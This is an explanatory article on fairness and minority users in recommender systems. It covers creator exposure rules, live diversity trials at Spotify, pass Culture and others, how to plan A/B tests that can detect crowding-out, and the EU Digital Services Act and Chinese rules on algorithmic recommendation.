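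If the platform guarantees every creator at least 12% of showings, the niche creator has an 88% chance of staying, but the platform also has to show the unpopular creator 12% of the time, and the total relevance of what users see falls by 16%. The platform could instead guarantee showings in proportion to each creator's overall relevance to users. Giving the niche creator 12% then requires almost no showings for the unpopular one, and total relevance falls by only about 4%. About 15 people in the second group bear most of that loss, because they see the niche creator instead of the popular one.

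The second rule looks better here, but De Pasquale and colleagues point out that it could drop a creator who is the only source of some viewpoint, or who would improve with support. They also describe a stricter standard, equal engagement, which requires the platform to show less relevant creators more often because they get fewer clicks per showing.

Platforms also have to decide how to count exposure. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) discounts lower ranks logarithmically, as NDCG does. It then adds up each provider's exposure across all users and compares the totals with a target.

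The platform can meet the target over time instead of in every list. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a controller that raises a group's scores in proportion to how far its exposure has fallen behind schedule. A news site with a weekly target for sports coverage could meet most of it at weekends, when more sports readers visit, and so show less sport to people who don't want it.

### What exposure for items costs users

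In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) study how much the worst-served user loses when the system guarantees the worst-served item a minimum utility. They measure each user's utility as a share of what that user's favourite item would give, and each item's utility as a share of what it would get if the system showed it to everyone.

Users lose less from fairness to items when their tastes differ more. If half of users love A and half love B, showing everyone their favourite also gives both items plenty of exposure, so fairness to items takes nothing away from users. If everyone loves A and barely likes B, the strictest fairness rule shows B half the time and roughly halves the value users get. Greenwood and colleagues prove that, for two groups with opposite tastes, the loss is smallest when the groups are the same size and grows as one group's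 share increases. They recommend applying exposure rules to the whole population rather than separately within groups of similar users, where the loss would be greater.

Their second result concerns users with unknown tastes. Suppose half of the known users value item A at 1 and item B at 0, the other half have the opposite tastes, and everyone values a third item, C, at 0.1. The system estimates that a new user values both A and B at 0.5, the average. Showing C instead of the user's favourite item lowers a known user's utility by 0.9, but the estimated loss for a new user is only 0.4, so the system meets C's quota by showing it to new users. In the model, poor estimates reduce the worst-served user's utility by at most half without an exposure rule, but can remove nearly all of it under the strictest rule. Minority users with little history might face the same risk.

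Greenwood and colleagues then built a test recommender for computer science papers on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before publication. Without fairness rules, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% chance of reaching any user. In samples of 200 papers and 500 authors, guaranteeing the worst-served paper up to 90% of the highest minimum achievable made recommendations only slightly worse for the worst-served user. The loss rose steeply beyond 90%, and it was larger among authors with similar interests.

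When the researchers hid the histories of a tenth of the users, those users got poor recommendations with or without the exposure rule. On average, the rule didn't worsen the damage from missing data, because these recommendations were already poor. This is reassuring about exposure rules, but not about the quality of recommendations for users with little data. The experiment measured utility as the similarity between a paper and the user's own earlier work, not by what anyone would have read.

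### What happened in live tests

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from offline tests on old logs. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach reviewed 53 papers and found that 88% used only offline tests, while four reported user studies and one reported a field test. They also note that papers almost always report only averages over all users.

Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues (2023) ran the field test at the Norwegian broadcaster TV 2 and reported it in *Evaluating The Effects of Calibrated Popularity Bias Mitigation*. Their method matched the popularity of recommended programmes to that of programmes the user had watched. According to Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, it promoted less popular programmes without reducing the click rate. The result depended on where the researchers drew the line between popular and unpopular programmes, and some settings may change the recommendations too little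 to have a measurable effect.

A larger test had a very different outcome. The French government's pass Culture app gives young people credit to spend on books, films, concerts and other cultural activities. Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues (2025), in *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes*, tested two ways of diversifying the app's homepage on about 400,000 users for ten days.

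A determinantal point process selects items at random, but favours sets whose members differ. It represents each item as a vector, and is more likely to choose a set the larger the volume its vectors span. For two vectors of length 1, this "volume" is the sine of the angle between them, which is 0 for identical items and 1 for unrelated ones. One version of the system favoured both variety and items that suited the user, and the other favoured only variety. Recommendations in categories, venues and genres that are new to the user add points to the diversity score, which has a maximum of 6.5.

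| | Click rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 0.54% | 3.13 |
| Variety and personal relevance | 0.34% | 3.51 |
| Variety only | 0.29% | 3.59 |

The click rate fell by 37% in one version and 46% in the other, while the diversity score rose by 12% and 15%. An offline test had predicted that relevance would fall by only about a quarter. The diversity score measures only what users saw. With so many fewer clicks, they probably chose fewer unfamiliar activities in total, unless a much larger share of the remaining clicks were on unfamiliar activities.

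Variety may not have caused the whole loss. The new versions picked 60 items from 1,000 candidates and then sorted those 60 by popularity. The existing system seems to have sorted all the candidates by popularity, so the new versions would also have removed many of the most popular items. Testing a version that picked 60 candidates at random would have separated the two effects.

A method that changes how the recommender is trained, instead of re-ranking its output, had a small positive result at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that retention and diversity both rose in a live test, with no loss of short-term engagement. The number of categories in which users showed real interest over a week rose by 0.097%, or about one extra category for every 100 users if the average user had ten.

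Users may not notice these changes. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe a study by Alves and colleagues in which 500 people saw film lists calibrated to include fewer blockbusters and more low-budget films. With suitable settings, people chose more low-budget films and rated the recommendations no lower, but they did not report noticing that the lists were fairer unless an explanation pointed it out.

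### Do the effects last once the system retrains?

The feedback loop could strengthen the effect of re-ranking, or the model's bias towards popular items could gradually outweigh it. Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, simulated 50 rounds of retraining. In each round, every user got 30 recommendations and added one of them to their history.

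They tested popularity calibration and xQuAD, a re-ranking method that promotes "long-tail" items, meaning those outside the smallest set of popular items that accounts for 80% of interactions. On MovieLens, both methods kept popularity bias lower throughout the simulation, but the effect was notable only at the higher weights of 0.6 and 0.8 (on a scale from 0 to 1). On Epinions, a much sparser dataset of product reviews, the effect was often limited even at those weights. xQuAD was often better than calibration at getting long-tail items into the lists.

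The word "lasting" overstates the result. The simulation applied the re-ranking in every round, so it shows that the remedies keep working while they are switched on, but not that the model learned to serve niche items better. Switching off the re-ranking after 25 rounds and continuing to retrain the model would test that.

The simulated users also chose at random from their 30 recommendations, so a niche item was as likely to be clicked and logged as any other, however badly it suited the user. Real users would ignore many of the promoted items, and the next model would learn that those items were unpopular. The fairness measures compared popular and unpopular items, not groups of users, so the study can't show whether people with niche tastes got better lists.

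The gains for minorities may be incomplete. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Akpinar and colleagues of a network that recommends people to connect with. Fairness measures improved overall, but minority groups remained at a disadvantage in the long run. Timing may also matter. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a method that shows users new items in ordered pairs, so that every creator gets a chance to prove their quality. It made outcomes fairer for creators without reducing user satisfaction if the platform used it from an early stage, but it helped less when the existing log was strongly biased.

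Long-run effects on creators are hard to test on live platforms. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system that sends each new upload to 200 selected users. Its developers split both creators and users into test groups, but creators' activity rose too slowly to measure in a single experiment. They instead tracked how many new items reached a set number of viewers, and measured activity in a longer combined test.

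### Who should decide the mix?

Someone has to choose λ, the categories, and how much exposure creators should get. Rampisela notes that fairness in recommendation has no universal definition, and that users, creators and platforms have different ideas of what is fair.

One view is that users should decide, since Eve knows she likes opera, whatever her history suggests. Holzleitner and colleagues cite a simulation by Buhayh and colleagues in which people could switch between a general recommender and one that specialised in a niche genre. Niche users and the creators they liked both benefited. This works only for tastes that have a specialised recommender, and people may rarely use a setting if they don't notice its effects.

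User control also can't settle how to share exposure among creators, because each person's choices affect what is available to everyone else. Greenwood and colleagues cite an argument by Farastu and colleagues that exposure rules place most of the burden on users with flexible tastes. If users could describe their own tastes, they would therefore have a reason to exaggerate how fussy they are.

Platforms can see these wider effects better. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that the best definition of fairness depends on how users and creators respond, and the platform has the data to find out. A platform's interests can still conflict with those of minority users. In Keinan and Ben-Porat's example, the policy that produced the most likes drove away nearly all users of one type. Holzleitner and colleagues report that music artists have asked for more visibility for niche work.

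The pass Culture app shows what a public standard can look like. The state pays for the credit and wants young people to try new kinds of culture, so unlike a commercial service, it has a reason to accept fewer clicks. The diversity score, which the team uses to report to the Ministry of Culture and others, gives 2.5 points for a new category and 0.5 for a new genre. Recommending a first theatre visit to a manga reader therefore scores at least five times as much as recommending an unfamiliar genre of book. That weighting is a judgement about cultural policy that click data can't validate.

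## Running a live trial and meeting legal duties

A team that has changed its training objective or re-ranked its lists still has to find out how real users respond. The usual method is an A/B test, in which a platform randomly assigns users to the new or current version and compares the results. Most A/B tests are too short and include too few minority users to detect crowding-out.

### Planning a trial that could detect crowding-out

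Before the trial starts, the team should write down the groups it will compare and the outcomes it will measure, so that it can't pick out chance differences afterwards. It should group users by their stated tastes or by their behaviour before the trial. If the new version stops recommending opera, someone who listened mainly to opera in March may look mainstream by June, and an analyst who grouped users by their June listening would miss the harm.

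At least two outcomes matter for each group. One is the share of members who still use the service after a set time, which measures disengagement. The other is how much of the remaining members' consumption still comes from the kinds of items they preferred at the start, which can reveal crowding-out.

The trial should also span several retrainings, because the feedback loop can't operate until a model has learned from users' responses to its own lists. Few trials last that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, whose typical experiments lasted between three days and three months. In an earlier survey of 13 organisations, most experiments ran for two weeks or less. If a model retrains monthly, a two-week test covers one retraining at most.

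After launch, the platform should keep a small long-term control group on the old version. The old version should still retrain on its usual schedule, since a frozen model would become out of date and make the new version look better than it is. The control group also needs enough minority users. On a service with 10 million users, a 1% control group includes about 5,000 members of a group that makes up 5% of users. If 60% of them normally stay, the team could reliably detect only changes of about two percentage points or more. Sampling more heavily from the minority would let the team detect smaller changes.

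### Twenty times the enrolment for a 5% group

A standard formula gives the number of users needed in each version for an 80% chance of detecting a change:

users per version = 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ size of the change)²

In a podcast experiment at Spotify, users in the control group streamed 0.077 podcasts each on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.508. A 10% change is 0.0077 streams, so the formula gives 15.7 × (0.508 ÷ 0.0077)², or about 68,000 users per version.

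| Whose response the team wants to measure | Needed in each version | Total enrolment, if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 68,000 users | 137,000 |
| A group that makes up 5% of users | 68,000 group members | 2.7 million |

To detect a change of a given size in the minority group, the trial needs as many group members as it would need users to detect that change in the whole population, assuming that the group's behaviour varies as much. Only one in 20 enrolled users belongs to the group, so total enrolment has to be 20 times as large. With only 137,000 people enrolled, the team could reliably detect a change in the group only if it was at least about 45%, because the smallest detectable change is larger for the group than for the whole population by a factor of the square root of 20, or about 4.5.

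A service with a million users has only 50,000 members of such a group, so it couldn't run this trial even if it enrolled all of them. It would have to aim to detect larger changes or measure a less variable outcome.

### Counting only the users who stay

Suppose a trial assigns 1,000 niche listeners to each version. By the end, 800 people on the old version are still active and listen for an average of 10 hours a month. On the new version, 500 are still active and listen for an average of 12 hours. Average listening among active users is 20% higher on the new version. But total listening is 6,000 hours a month on the new version and 8,000 on the old one, so listening per person enrolled is 25% lower on the new version.

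The remedy is to include everyone assigned to the trial and count zero hours for those who left. Even this misses people who never opened the app during the test. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments contain too many highly active users and can leave out people who happen not to visit. The missing people probably include minority users who have already started to disengage.

### When both versions learn from the same log

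In most A/B tests of recommender systems, both versions train on data from all users, so each benefits from data the other collected. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias.

A live trial can underestimate crowding-out when the old and new versions learn from a shared log. Suppose the new version never shows silent films, but only 5% of users have it. The other 95% keep clicking on silent films, so the log still contains nearly all the usual information about who likes them. Once everyone has the new version, those clicks stop and later models have nothing to learn from.

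Brennan and colleagues found signs of this bias in a test on a large recommender system, which gave recently published content more prominence in a quarter of countries. Engagement with that content also rose in the control countries, and it rose most where viewing overlapped with that in the treated countries. This evidence isn't conclusive because it compares periods before and during the test. In their simulations, ordinary A/B tests sometimes overestimated by nearly a factor of ten how often users accepted an algorithm's recommendations.

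One solution is to train each version only on its own users' data, but this works badly for small groups. If a platform has 10 million users and tests the new model on 1% of them, a group that makes up 5% of users gives the new model only 5,000 people to learn from, while the old model has nearly 500,000. The new model could fail these users because it has so little data. The test is fairer if both versions get equally large groups of users and everyone else is left out of the comparison, but both models still have less data than they would after a launch.

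Another solution is to assign each cluster of similar users, such as a country, to a single version. This lets less data leak between versions but makes the results less precise. If the clusters reflect taste, all the opera fans may end up on the same version, with no opera fans on another version to compare them with.

Small trials can also underestimate a remedy's benefit. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) points out that creators respond to the system that most users have. A version that helps niche creators may therefore show little benefit until the platform launches it widely enough for those creators to make more content.

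### Clicks in place of retention

Platforms care about retention but usually base decisions on quicker measures such as clicks. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases.

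The exceptions often involve the quality or relevance of content, which crowding-out affects. When Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant, people put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually came back less often. Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals for a random group of users, who were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. A minority user who clicks more may likewise be searching harder for something to watch.

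Retention also changes slowly. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, a change in ranking takes about a month to have half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the remaining effect keeps halving each month, a two-week test captures a little over a quarter of the total and a three-month test almost 90%. The Netflix figure covers decisions for users as a whole, so it doesn't show that short tests predict what happens to small groups.

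### What Spotify's podcast experiment found

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues' *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) analysed the Spotify podcast experiment, which ran for two weeks in 2019. It included 852,937 paying subscribers who had never streamed a podcast on the service. Each saw a row of ten suggestions. For the treatment group, a neural network chose podcasts using each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the podcasts most popular with people of the same age, gender and country.

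Holtz and colleagues measured individual diversity by how evenly a person's streams were spread over 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime. They measured aggregate diversity by how much people's category mixes differed from the average mix.

| Outcome | Effect of personalising | People included |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% | Everyone |
| Number of people who streamed a podcast | +36.33% | Everyone |
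| Individual diversity | −11.51% | Only people who streamed |
| Individual diversity | +21.16% | Everyone, counting non-streamers as zero |
| Aggregate diversity | +5.96% | Only people who streamed |

The comparison includes everyone assigned in the experiment, so it clearly shows that the treatment increased streams. The increase came from more people trying podcasts, not from heavier listening by people who would have tried one anyway.

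The 11.51% fall in individual diversity is weaker evidence, and Holtz and colleagues say it isn't causal. Personalisation changed who streamed, so the streamers in the two groups weren't comparable. Suppose 100 people in the control group stream podcasts, with an average diversity of 0.60. In the treatment group, 100 similar people stream with the same average diversity, and 36 others try a podcast for the first time, with an average diversity of 0.30. The treatment group's average is then 0.52, which is 13% lower, although nobody's listening has narrowed.

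Holtz and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who would have streamed under either version, and again found a fall. That estimate assumes that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between people. The rise in aggregate diversity may also be partly due to the newcomers, because it too was measured only among people who streamed.

Streams were also less concentrated, which is more encouraging for minority tastes. Among the top 1,000 podcasts, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.692 to 0.642, so less popular podcasts got a larger share. This is the opposite of crowding-out, but the comparison was with a popularity list, which is easy to beat. Spotify also didn't update the suggestions during the experiment, so the feedback loop could not operate. The effects faded quickly when Spotify temporarily removed the row after the experiment.

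### Do people with broad tastes stay longer?

Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, scored each user by how similar the songs they played were to one another. They call users who play similar songs specialists and users who play varied songs generalists. Someone who plays only current chart hits counts as a specialist, so specialists don't necessarily have niche tastes.

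Among subscribers active in July 2018, generalists were up to 25 percentage points less likely than equally active specialists to have left a year later. Generalists on the free service were also up to 35 percentage points more likely to start paying. Songs people chose themselves were more varied than songs algorithms or playlist editors chose for them. People whose listening became more varied over the year shifted towards choosing their own songs.

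All of these findings are correlations. Anderson and colleagues note that varied listening and staying subscribed could both be signs that someone loves music. If so, pushing specialists towards more varied music wouldn't keep them subscribed, and might annoy them. The podcast experiment doesn't resolve this, because it did not test whether changing diversity affected how many people left.

Anderson and colleagues also ran a one-week randomised test with 540,000 users of Spotify's free service, varying the order of songs in seven playlists. Ordering songs by relevance to the user instead of by popularity raised the number of songs played by 25.66% for specialists and 10.03% for generalists. The results do not show whether it affected how many people kept using the service.

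### A rule for deciding what to ship

A simple rule is to set the largest loss that any group may suffer, and launch a new version only if the trial rules out a larger loss. Suppose the limit is a fall of one percentage point in the share of users who stay for 90 days. The following results are invented and assume a trial with 300,000 users on each version.

| Group | Change in share who stay (points) | 95% range | Within the limit? |
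|---|---|---|---|
| All users | +0.40 | +0.15 to +0.65 | Yes |
| Mainstream users (95%) | +0.44 | +0.19 to +0.69 | Yes |
| Niche users (5%) | −0.40 | −1.51 to +0.71 | Not shown |

The team can't launch this version under the rule, because the niche group's true loss could be as large as 1.51 points. The usual practice would allow the launch, because the average rose and the niche group's loss isn't statistically significant. To meet the rule, the team has to enrol more niche users or improve the new version. If the new version had no effect on niche users, and about 60% of them normally stay, the team would need about 38,000 of them on each version for an 80% chance of passing.

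Checking more groups makes the rule harder to pass. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing for each of five groups, and the results are independent, it passes for all five only 33% of the time. Raising that overall chance back to 80% takes about 70% more users in each group. The team should therefore protect only a few groups, each chosen for a good reason.

Small permitted losses can also add up. If a group loses 1% of its members with each of ten launches, it loses almost 10% in total. The platform therefore also needs a limit on the total loss, which it can check against the long-term control group.

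The ranking team shouldn't set these limits, because it has an interest in launching its own work. Senior managers responsible for the whole service would be a better choice, provided they consult people from the affected groups and fix the limits before seeing any results. In the EU, the largest platforms must already have a compliance function that is independent of their operational teams, and it could check that the company follows the rule. Publishing the limits would let users judge whether they are reasonable.

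### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the main European law on recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to explain in their terms and conditions the main factors that determine what they recommend, and why some matter more than others. Eve can learn from this that watch history affects her list, but not how well the list serves people like her.

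Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have stricter duties. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, Articles 34 and 35 require them to assess and reduce "systemic risks", taking the design of their recommender systems into account. These risks include discrimination and harm to mental well-being. Serving women worse than men on a job site could count as discrimination, but serving silent film fans worse than other viewers would not.

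Article 38 requires the same platforms to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't profile the user. This version often shows the newest or most popular items. It would probably do little for Eve, since a list of the most popular films is unlikely to include a silent one.

Under Article 40, approved researchers can apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, through a procedure in place since October 2025. Platforms must also give eligible researchers access to publicly available data. Such access could greatly help the study of minority users because, as Pappalardo and colleagues note, platforms routinely run controlled experiments but restrict outsiders' access to the results.

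### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The European Commission enforces these duties for the largest platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Later cases have focused on risk assessments, illegal goods and addictive design.

*What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026), an overview from the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, reports that the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million. The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service, including whether its recommender promoted illegal products. Temu has since agreed to examine its recommender and to use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European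 digital law* (2026). The largest DSA fine so far is €550 million, for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal products (Stan, 2026, *AliExpress fine*).

The case closest to echo chambers is about TikTok. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* that the company appeared to have broken the DSA. The more someone interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more of them the feed recommends, and the Commission considers this "rabbit hole" dangerous, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. TikTok disputes the findings, which could lead to a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).

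TikTok's risk assessment shows why results by group matter. Isola (2026) observes in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that the assessment describes the risks to minors and adults separately but gives one set of ratings for the whole category. The risk remaining after TikTok's safeguards is rated "Medium", so a reader can't tell whether it is higher for minors.

The evidence for that rating also doesn't fit the problem, because TikTok cites figures on videos it removed for breaking its rules, while the runs of similar videos it tries to break up are within those rules. Isola also criticises TikTok for reporting how many people use its safety tools but not whether the tools work. A randomised trial could measure how often vulnerable users see long runs of similar videos with and without the safeguards.

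### China's rules on "information cocoons"

Chinese officials use the term "information cocoon" for roughly what this field calls a filter bubble. China's Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendations in Internet Information Services, which took effect in March 2022, require platforms to tell users that they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles. Platforms must also let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags used to target them. The rules encourage platforms to remove duplicate content and break up runs of similar items, but don't set a numerical target.

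From November 2024 to February 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other government bodies ran a campaign against harmful uses of algorithms. Information cocoons were one of its main targets. The authorities told platforms to recommend more varied content, to stop pushing very similar items that encourage compulsive use, and not to force users to choose interest tags. In 2025, Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, published explanations of how its recommendations work.

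A requirement to show varied content addresses filter bubbles more directly than the DSA does, but a platform could meet it and still crowd out minority tastes.

### Accuracy by group is not a legal requirement

Neither the DSA nor the Chinese rules require platforms to report how accurate their recommendations are for different groups of users. The nearest duty in the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated content moderation is, separately for each official EU language. This shows that lawmakers can require accuracy figures by group, but doing so for recommendations would be harder because the law would have to define both the groups and a measure of accuracy.

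The Chinese rules ban unreasonable differences in prices and other terms of sale based on users' habits or preferences, and specifically protect minors and older people. A platform could follow all of these rules and still give one group much worse recommendations than another.

A regulator could already ask for such figures when poor service to a group is plausibly a systemic risk under the DSA, such as discrimination in job recommendations. For groups defined only by unusual tastes, reporting is voluntary.
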